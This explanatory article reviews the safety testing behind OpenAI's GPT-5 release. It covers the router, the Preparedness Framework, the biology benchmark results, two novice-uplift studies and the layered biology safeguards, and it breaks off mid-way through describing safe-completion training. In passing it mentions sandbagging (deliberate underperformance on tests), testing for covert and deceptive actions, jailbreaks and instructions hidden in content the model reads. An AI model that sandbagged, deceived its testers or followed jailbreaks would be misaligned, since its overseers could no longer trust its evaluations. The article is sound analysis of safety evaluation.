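# The safety evaluations behind GPT-5's release to all ChatGPT users

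## What was released in August 2025 and how OpenAI decides on a release

GPT-5 is a family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write answers to what people type. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 and made it the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Before the release, OpenAI and nine named outside organisations tested the models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and for deception and more ordinary failings. OpenAI reported the results on the day of the release in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is the document OpenAI publishes with a model to describe its safety tests and safeguards. Most public knowledge of the testing comes from this card, so OpenAI chose what to report about its own product. METR, one of the outside testers, also published its own full report.

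### The models and the router

In August 2025, OpenAI released two main models in ChatGPT under the single name GPT-5. The faster one, gpt-5-main, answers most questions. The slower one, gpt-5-thinking, is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI trains it to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Over time, the model learns to try different strategies and correct more of its errors as it reasons.

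A router chooses which model answers each message, based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit request ("think hard about this"). OpenAI keeps training the router on live data about when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer, and how often answers prove correct, so the share of conversations that reached the reasoning model could change after the safety tests had ended.

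| GPT-5 model | Role | Predecessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-main | Fast answers to most questions | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller fast model that takes over at the usage limit | GPT-4o-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model for harder questions | OpenAI o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model that takes over at the usage limit | OpenAI o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model, for developers only | GPT-4.1-nano |
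| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with extra computation running in parallel | OpenAI o3 Pro |

The last row, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is a setting rather than a separate model. OpenAI treated the safety results for gpt-5-thinking as strong proxies for that setting and did not rerun the tests, except in biology, where it tested both. Developers could also use gpt-5-thinking and its smaller versions through the API, which lets other companies build a model into their own software.

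### What free users received

According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default for everyone signed in to ChatGPT. Free users could already reach a reasoning model through a "Think Longer" option in the prompt bar, according to Engadget's *GPT-5 is here and it's free for everyone*, but most did not know that OpenAI had more capable models. With GPT-5, they no longer had to select an option to get reasoning.

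In its test results, OpenAI compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, its predecessor in the product line, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. These are sensible comparisons between models, but most free users had never used o3. They moved from GPT-4o to a system that included o3's successor, so a finding of "about as capable as o3" is little help in judging how large that change was.

At launch, free users could send only ten GPT-5 messages every five hours (roughly fifty a day at most) before a mini model took over, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), which took the limits from an OpenAI support document. They could also manually select gpt-5-thinking for one message a day. Subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the main paid plans, got 80 messages every three hours and 200 manual gpt-5-thinking messages a week. The router could also switch a conversation to gpt-5-thinking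 automatically, and OpenAI did not count these switches against the weekly quotas. The published limits did not specify how many of a free user's messages the router could send to the reasoning model.

ChatGPT as a whole had more than 700 million weekly users, according to a 29 September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Signed-out users first got a GPT-5 model on 22 October, and only the fast one, by then called GPT-5 Instant.

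OpenAI rolled out GPT-5 over several days. Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts began to receive it on 7 August, and Enterprise and Edu accounts were due to follow the next week. OpenAI warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users. At one point on launch day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5 had reached 20% of paid users. In a post the next day, reproduced by the software developer and AI blogger Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the router had broken for "a chunk of the day" and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI was also adjusting the router's decision boundary, and the wider rollout was running late because of its scale. On 12 August OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and raised the Plus quota for gpt-5-thinking to 3,000 messages a week.

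OpenAI staged the release according to engineering capacity. None of these announcements made the next group's access depend on how the previous group had used the model.

Automatic reasoning for free users lasted about four months. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free accounts and for Go, a low-cost plan. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model at the time, unless they picked "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, the change would save money because many people never look at which model they are using. It affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on reporting by *WIRED*. OpenAI had already released GPT-5's successor,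 GPT-5.1, on 12 November, and it retired the GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In late October 2026 free users still had to ask for reasoning through an option labelled "Think", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

### The Preparedness Framework

The rules for a release of this kind stand in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability becomes a "tracked category" if the risk meets five criteria:

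- There is a plausible causal path from the ability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm is severe in the sense just given.
- The risk is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with earlier tools (OpenAI takes those of 2021 as its example).
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can undo it.

Three categories qualified in April 2025, each with two thresholds. An ability is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route.

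| Tracked category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment attached, takes a regulated or new biological threat through the full production cycle with no human stepping in |
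| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets automatically or by finding and exploiting, without human work, the kinds of flaw that matter in real attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
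| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generational advance (such as o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology as a precaution, and as below High in the other two categories. In the biology threshold, "novice" means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that only uplift counts, which is researchers' term for what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do with other resources. OpenAI's baseline for those other resources is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model could therefore reach the High threshold without being more useful to a would-be attacker than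 a rival chatbot of 2025.

If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company, as well as tighter security against theft. If a model reaches High in self-improvement, only the tighter security is required. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, it said it had no model at that level.

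Below the tracked categories OpenAI lists five "research categories", areas that might lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, spreads and gathers resources by itself
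- the undermining of safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Sandbagging is especially important among them because a model that hides its abilities makes the evidence for everything else unreliable. If a model does this, OpenAI plans to either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities instead of using the measured score.

Many harms fall outside the framework. OpenAI moved political persuasion out of it in April 2025 and also studies effects on users' emotional well-being outside it. Flattery, poor medical advice and failures with people in distress have no High threshold. OpenAI tested for several of these before releasing GPT-5, but under this policy no score on those tests would have required it to hold back the release.

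### From test results to a decision

Every model in scope first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. OpenAI gathers the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The SAG considers the scores but is not bound by them. It can decide whether the model has reached either level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as work with human experts or a laboratory study.

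If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It lists the measures against each plausible route to severe harm, gives the evidence that they work, and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI lists release to gradually wider groups of users, with monitoring for abuse, as one possible safeguard.

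The SAG makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision, including which remaining risks to accept. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members, and it can decide without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The SAG may consult independent experts, and outside testing takes place when OpenAI considers it warranted and finds it available.

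OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

The SAG recommended treating gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry and found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI has published only a summary of the Safeguards Report behind that finding, withholding details that could help an attacker.

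### How to read the tests

A model with safety training refuses many of the questions testers use to measure what it can do. OpenAI therefore also trains a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse, and uses it to estimate what an attacker could obtain if the safety training failed. A high virology score for the helpful-only model shows what the model knows, but the released version may decline to share any of that knowledge.

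In red teaming, people test the protections by deliberately trying, sometimes with automated help, to make the system produce something harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety rules. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The main aim of OpenAI's biology safeguards was to prevent universal jailbreaks, because building a weapon would take weeks or months of questions.

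OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task in testing might succeed with better prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act in steps), and attackers have more time than testers to find these improvements. OpenAI tests at high settings to bring its scores closer to the model's full ability. For example, it ran all its framework tests with the model's answers at their maximum trained length, above the "high" setting that developers could choose at launch.

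The lower bound applies only to performance on the task in the test, so the real danger is not always greater than the tests suggest. Even if a model beats specialists on written questions about laboratory work, a novice using it may be unable to do the work at a bench, and safeguards may stop the novice from getting the answers at all. A score can therefore understate the model's ability while overstating the help an ordinary user would get.

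"Pass@1" is the success rate on a single attempt. "Pass@12" counts a problem as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, which suits hacking, where an attacker can try again. OpenAI calculates its 95% confidence intervals by resampling the attempts on each problem, so the intervals account for variation between attempts but not for variation due to which problems are in the set. OpenAI acknowledges that they can be too narrow when a test is very small.

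### Who tested what

More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours in total on red teaming. All nine named outside organisations tested gpt-5-thinking, while evidence on gpt-5-main, the model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, comes mainly from OpenAI. Some of the outside testing used checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. SecureBio tested checkpoints from 13 and 26 July 2025, the second less than two weeks before release.

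| Tester | Subject of the tests | Model and access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The three tracked categories, biology safeguards, deception, everyday harms | Mainly gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, with helpful-only versions for some dangerous abilities |
| SecureBio (biosecurity organisation) | Biology knowledge, laboratory planning and design tasks | gpt-5-thinking and its helpful-only version |
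| Pattern Labs (AI security company) | Hacking: evading detection, attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws | gpt-5-thinking |
| METR (research nonprofit) | Autonomy: speeding up AI research, sabotage and sandbagging, replication outside human control | gpt-5-thinking over three weeks, with the chain of thought in some tests |
| Apollo Research (AI safety organisation) | Covert and deceptive actions | gpt-5-thinking and its helpful-only version, with limited access to the chain of thought |
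| Microsoft AI Red Team | 18 areas of harm, from malware to emotional dependency | Several checkpoints of gpt-5-thinking over several weeks |
| FAR.AI (AI safety research organisation) | Ways around the safeguards | gpt-5-thinking through the API, 80 hours in one week |
| Gray Swan (AI security company) | Jailbreaks for bioweapons questions; malicious instructions hidden in content the model reads | gpt-5-thinking, partly through a platform open to outside participants |
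| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Hacking, biology and chemistry, and safeguards | Early access to gpt-5-thinking |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Hacking, biology and chemistry, and safeguards | Early access to gpt-5-thinking, plus prototype safeguards and non-public details of their design |

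## Biology tests and the precautionary High designation

On most biology tests, gpt-5-thinking scored about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 without a High designation. OpenAI still designated gpt-5-thinking High, mainly because of the models it expected to release later. It did not claim that the tests had shown gpt-5-thinking to be dangerous.

OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as one category. It focuses its testing on biology, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and applies the result to both.

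### OpenAI's five tests

All five tests consist of written questions. Four cover troubleshooting, which means working out why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it. Scientists learn much of this by doing the work, and researchers call it tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a year later with a much stronger model, gives the hypothesis behind the focus on troubleshooting, which is that learning these practical skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to create a known threat.

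| Test | Format | Human scores | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers marked against a rubric | None given | Helpful-only model could assemble relevant information at all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions, several correct statements each | Median expert 22.1% | All models above the median |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | All models below both |
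| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%, consensus 80% | All models between the two, o3 highest |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions on 52 protocols | 12 PhD experts: 80th percentile 36.4% | gpt-5-thinking highest, one point above o3 |

The long-form questions are the part of the testing closest to an actual attack. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national-security work, and they cover five stages from the first idea to the release of an agent. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, marks the answers, and OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's. OpenAI concluded that the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking "seems to be able to synthesize" relevant information at every stage. This is a weak claim, and it may not require high scores. OpenAI's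 *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) used nearly the same words three weeks earlier about models with web access, and it reports that the two it named, o3 and ChatGPT agent, scored above 20% at each stage. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, is a relative of o3 that browses the web and operates a computer for the user.

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, supplied the virology questions. Each one describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so guessing earns very little. OpenAI had previously used an easier version with a single right answer per question, on which the average human scored 40% and even GPT-4o did better. After SecureBio made the test harder, the human score fell to 22.1%, but every model still exceeded it. The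 human score is a demanding baseline because each expert answered questions chosen to fit their own field.

The models did worst on ProtocolQA. FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, wrote the original multiple-choice questions. Each one describes the failed result of a published procedure into which a serious error has been introduced, and the model has to identify the remedy. OpenAI removed the answer options to make the test harder and more realistic. Models with web access can sometimes find the answers online, so OpenAI blocked certain sites and reviewed suspicious attempts by hand. It had first reported 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median scientist, but lowered the figure after a further search for contaminated answers. By August, no model reached the scientists' median.

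The tacit-knowledge test also came out of the work with Gryphon Scientific, and its questions are unpublished. Some have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. All models beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none matched the "consensus" score, which OpenAI calculates by taking the experts' most common response to each question as the group's answer. The test has 60 questions, by OpenAI's 2026 count, so the two human scores are about ten questions apart. The choice of questions alone gives a model's score of 70% a margin of error of roughly twelve points either way, so o3's lead over gpt-5-thinking is weak evidence that o3 has more of this knowledge.

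For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, PhD scientists wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then invented three realistic failures for each procedure, which a model cannot look up. The one-point lead of gpt-5-thinking over o3 amounts to one or two questions out of 156. With only twelve human experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people.

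OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking outperformed typical specialists on some written tests and fell short of them on another, and it did not clearly outperform o3 on any. None of the five tests involved a person using the model. High is defined by how much a novice gains from the model, so OpenAI had to infer that gain from what the model could do alone.

### SecureBio's external tests

SecureBio ran each of its tests ten times. These included the Virology Capabilities Test, described above, and private tests on high-risk human pathogens and general molecular biology that SecureBio built using the same method. Its World Class Biology test requires written answers that draw on expertise few scientists have.

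| Model | Virology | Virology, text only | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World Class Biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking (13 July) | 41.4% | 46.0% | 53.7% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only (26 July) | 37.7% | 40.6% | 42.9% | 48.2% | 46.6% |
| o3 | 42.0% | 44.8% | 58.3% | 49.2% | 44.1% |
| o3, helpful-only | – | 40.4% | 46.0% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | – | 45.8% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 37.4% |
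| Human experts | 22.6% | – | 30.8% | 32.4% | – |

SecureBio judged gpt-5-thinking similar to o3 overall. It was slightly weaker on questions that required selecting all the correct statements, and equal or slightly better on open-answer questions. Scores typically varied by one to four points between runs, as much as most of the differences between the two models. xAI's Grok 4 scored in the same range. An attacker in August 2025 therefore had other models with comparable knowledge, but their availability does not count under the framework, which uses a 2021 baseline.

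SecureBio also set longer tasks that required the model to plan, design or write code over many steps. The safety-trained gpt-5-thinking refused all of them, so the scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 1, come from the helpful-only version.

| Task | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer-based design task | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| The same task with a harder constraint | 0.579 | 0.493 |
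| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Long-form virology design | 0.825 | 0.830 |

Experienced scientists scored 0.22 on the robot task, level with o3 and somewhat above gpt-5-thinking. Overall, SecureBio found that the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking substantially outperformed experienced people on this set of tasks and was similar to, or slightly weaker than, the helpful-only o3. Its staff reached the same view of the two models after manually questioning them on hazardous topics.

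### Why the helpful-only version scored lower

A helpful-only version should score at least as high as the released one, but it scored lower on four of SecureBio's five written tests. Three of these gaps were larger than the variation between runs: 3.7 points on virology, 5.4 on the text-only questions and 10.8 on human pathogens.

Refusals cannot explain the helpful-only version's lower score, because they would have lowered the safety-trained version's score instead, and SecureBio saw few or none on the written tests. The two versions came from different dates in July, so part of the gap could reflect changes to the model in between. The extra training that removes refusals may also damage the model's other abilities somewhat. The helpful-only version of o3 scored about 12 points lower than the ordinary one on human pathogens and 8 points lower on molecular biology, though 3 points higher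 on World Class Biology. These results make damage from the training more plausible, since an unlucky choice of checkpoint is a less convincing explanation when it has to apply to two models.

Using whichever version scored higher easily solves this problem for the written tests, but not for the long tasks, because the safety-trained version refused them all. If removing refusals weakened the model on those tasks too, the helpful-only scores understate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the released version. The comparison with o3 is less affected, since both models had the same handicap. But the High threshold depends on the model's absolute capability, and SecureBio's figures suggest that nobody had fully elicited it.

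By September 2026 OpenAI had changed its method for the High tests. It scored the safety-trained GPT-6 Astra and counted each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI calls the result a conservative upper bound, but it can be a very loose one. Counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test from 63% to 90%, and would give 100% to a model that refused every question. OpenAI still used a helpful-only version of Astra for some tests of the Critical threshold, including three new tests of biological prediction, where it did slightly better than the released Astra on two and worse on one.

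### Why OpenAI chose High

OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It described the model as "on the cusp" of being able to do so, and said it applied the High designation mainly to ensure "organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, so if it waited for proof that a model was High, it would have to hold back the finished model while it built and tested them. Starting that work one model early makes practical sense. OpenAI already expected to need the safeguards in June 2025, when its executives told Axios that upcoming models would soon trigger the high-risk biology classification, according to Fortune (2025).

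ChatGPT agent was the first model to receive the designation, in July, and OpenAI explained its reasoning in more detail then. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI believed that recent gains that each looked minor could together push a model over it. This is a good argument against judging each model only by how much it differs from the previous one. High refers to an absolute level of help, which models can reach through a series of small gains without any single release standing out.

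ChatGPT agent also showed a measured improvement over o3. SecureBio gave it ten World Class Biology questions that required thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio's reviewers thought its ability to find and combine many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts use a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and saw the largest benefit for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, because the model made errors that could cause even a semi-experienced person to lose months of work and thousands of dollars. They were most concerned about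 a resourceful novice who kept trying.

The argument from accumulated gains is much weaker for gpt-5-thinking. SecureBio found no general improvement over o3, and ChatGPT agent with browsing still scored higher on ProtocolQA. That leaves only the judgement from July that this generation of models was already close to the High threshold.

That judgement applies to o3 as well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that o3, the leading reasoning model on the virology test, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own areas of specialisation. If OpenAI's tests justified caution about gpt-5-thinking in August, it is hard to see why they did not justify the same caution about o3 in April. Web access doesn't explain the difference, since both models could search the web in ChatGPT. OpenAI may have become more cautious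 between April and July, which would be reasonable, but that would be a change in its judgement, not in the models. It did not explain why the earlier scores had been compatible with a lower classification.

OpenAI also did not say what scores would have settled the matter either way. In August 2025 it described only one of the human scores, the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, as an indicative threshold. The others were baselines, and OpenAI did not say what would follow from passing or missing them. By September 2026 it had set a threshold for each of the four troubleshooting tests: 31% for virology, 54% for ProtocolQA, 80% for tacit knowledge and the same 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench. Before any adjustment for refusals, gpt-5-thinking passes the virology threshold on SecureBio's figures and misses those for ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. These mixed results are roughly what one would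 expect of a model "on the cusp", but they could also support almost any decision.

The lack of a clear rule did less harm than it could have because OpenAI erred toward more protection. The objection would be far more serious if OpenAI had used the same uncertain results to classify the model below High. However, the designation did not cover gpt-5-main. OpenAI first treated one of its fast models as High in May 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

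### What happened when novices used these models

Two studies published in February 2026 gave mid-2025 models to people with little biological training and compared their results with those of people who had only the internet. These studies are the most direct public evidence on whether models of this generation met the High definition.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, to complete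 five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The researchers told them the goals but gave no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce.

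The AI group did better in other respects. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled analysis was not part of the original plan, and the range includes the possibility of no benefit.

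Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The results are evidence against a dramatic effect, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one, which might still count as "meaningful" help under OpenAI's definition.

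Participants in the trial had o3 from the beginning, along with models from Anthropic and Google, but got GPT-5 only on its release, the 28th of the 39 days. Since SecureBio found the OpenAI models similar in biology, the results are a reasonable guide to gpt-5-thinking as well. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters for dangerous content, so these filters cannot explain the small effect. The comparison group used the internet without chatbots, which resembles the tools of 2021 and is therefore close to the comparison OpenAI's framework calls for. But the laboratory was already equipped, the participants did not have to acquire materials, and the researchers had simplified parts of the work. An attacker would face additional obstacles, and AI might help with those more or less than it did with the laboratory work.

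Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tested novices at a computer instead. Participants answered difficult questions from eight sets of tests, including the four that SecureBio had used on gpt-5-thinking, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They could use o3 and several rival models, but not GPT-5. The effect here was large, with accuracy rising from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

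On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts who had no AI. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The exception was molecular biology, where they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%. The models often did better alone than the people using them, and the best one scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test. AI made no clear difference on one long design task, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance.

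The study's results are less certain than its large numbers suggest. Only ten people took the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, whereas Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the other 47 participants, who did the programming tasks. Participants also unavoidably knew when they had AI. Still, a rise from 5% to 28% on the virology test is hard to attribute to these weaknesses alone.

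The two studies are consistent if the models were good at supplying answers but the novices had trouble turning those answers into working experiments. Some of the behaviour in the laboratory trial supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. The models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents in a task that required choosing the right genetic material. A novice may miss errors like these that an expert would notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group believed the models were less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

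OpenAI chose troubleshooting questions because it thought practical laboratory skill was the obstacle, and its models did well on several of them. But in the laboratory, access to models with similar scores barely changed the number of people who finished the work. A high score on such a test evidently does not mean that a novice with the model will have the skill. On present evidence, gpt-5-thinking probably fell short of the High definition for most novices in August 2025. OpenAI still had good reason to apply the safeguards, because the size of the effect was uncertain and the experts worried about the rare novice who persists.

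### How OpenAI classified later models

OpenAI had justified the designation by pointing to future models, and later models did improve on written knowledge. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the virology test, more than ten points above gpt-5-thinking. It was the first OpenAI model to outscore every human expert who had taken the test. It also scored 64.7% on human pathogens and 56.2% on molecular biology.

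The High designation became standard across the product line. After GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, OpenAI applied it to all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) and to the August versions of Sol and Luna that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI used firmer language than in 2025 for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for the life sciences, and wrote that the biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability".

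GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the following scores on the four troubleshooting tests that OpenAI had used for GPT-5.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

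Astra passed three of the four with the adjustment for refusals, and two without it. Before adjustment, it still scored slightly below the median scientist of 2025 on ProtocolQA, even though it was far more capable than gpt-5-thinking in general. Either this skill has improved very little or something other than skill limits scores on the test, such as questions with more than one defensible answer. OpenAI thinks models may soon score too high on the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench for the tests to distinguish between them, and is considering whether to retire both.

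Thirteen months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI was still treating its strongest model as High "precautionarily". It said it had considered earlier laboratory studies of uplift, and that further studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

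## How the biology safeguards work and how well they were measured

OpenAI's rules required safeguards against misuse once it designated gpt-5-thinking High in biology. It used four layers: the model's safety training, a fast classifier that picks out biology conversations, a reasoning monitor that checks the answers, and account reviews that can lead to a ban. OpenAI had built this system for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier, and much of the evidence that it works comes from that product.

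### The threat model

OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts on a threat model, an account of who might misuse the AI model and how. It covers novices, who might use the model to obtain, make and release a known biological threat, and experts, who might use it to create, modify and deploy known threats more easily. The High threshold describes the danger from novices and doesn't mention experts, but OpenAI's advisers thought the expert scenario worrying enough to guard against as well.

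OpenAI mapped how an attacker might acquire or alter a known respiratory virus, and listed dozens of techniques involved, to find where AI would help most. It concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. The whole design of the safeguards depends on this estimate. If an attack requires many answers, the safeguards can let an occasional one through and still stop the attack, as long as OpenAI notices the attacker in time.

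In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised this approach on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. She also asked how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user, but OpenAI has not published a figure. The estimate of weeks or months may also shrink as models improve. SecureBio's virologists found that ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at handling background knowledge, experimental design and protocols in a single request, so an attacker would need fewer requests.

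OpenAI sorts biological content into three main categories, and uses them both to train the model and to run the monitor.

| Category | What it covers | Intended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weaponization | Help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders or optimising an attack | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine | Give only general information |
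| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work, computer-based research or obtaining materials | Answer |

High-risk dual use is the difficult category, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send exactly the same question.

### How the model learns to answer in part

A user might ask gpt-5-thinking why the virus they are growing in cell culture gives poor yields. Most people who ask this probably have good reasons, but detailed troubleshooting counts as high-risk dual use because it would help them propagate a virus.

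OpenAI trained o3 and earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily this fails. o3 answered in full when a request for the specifications of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic material from a distance read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information was worded to sound slightly more suspicious.

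For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", a training method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's intent. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

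*r = h × s*

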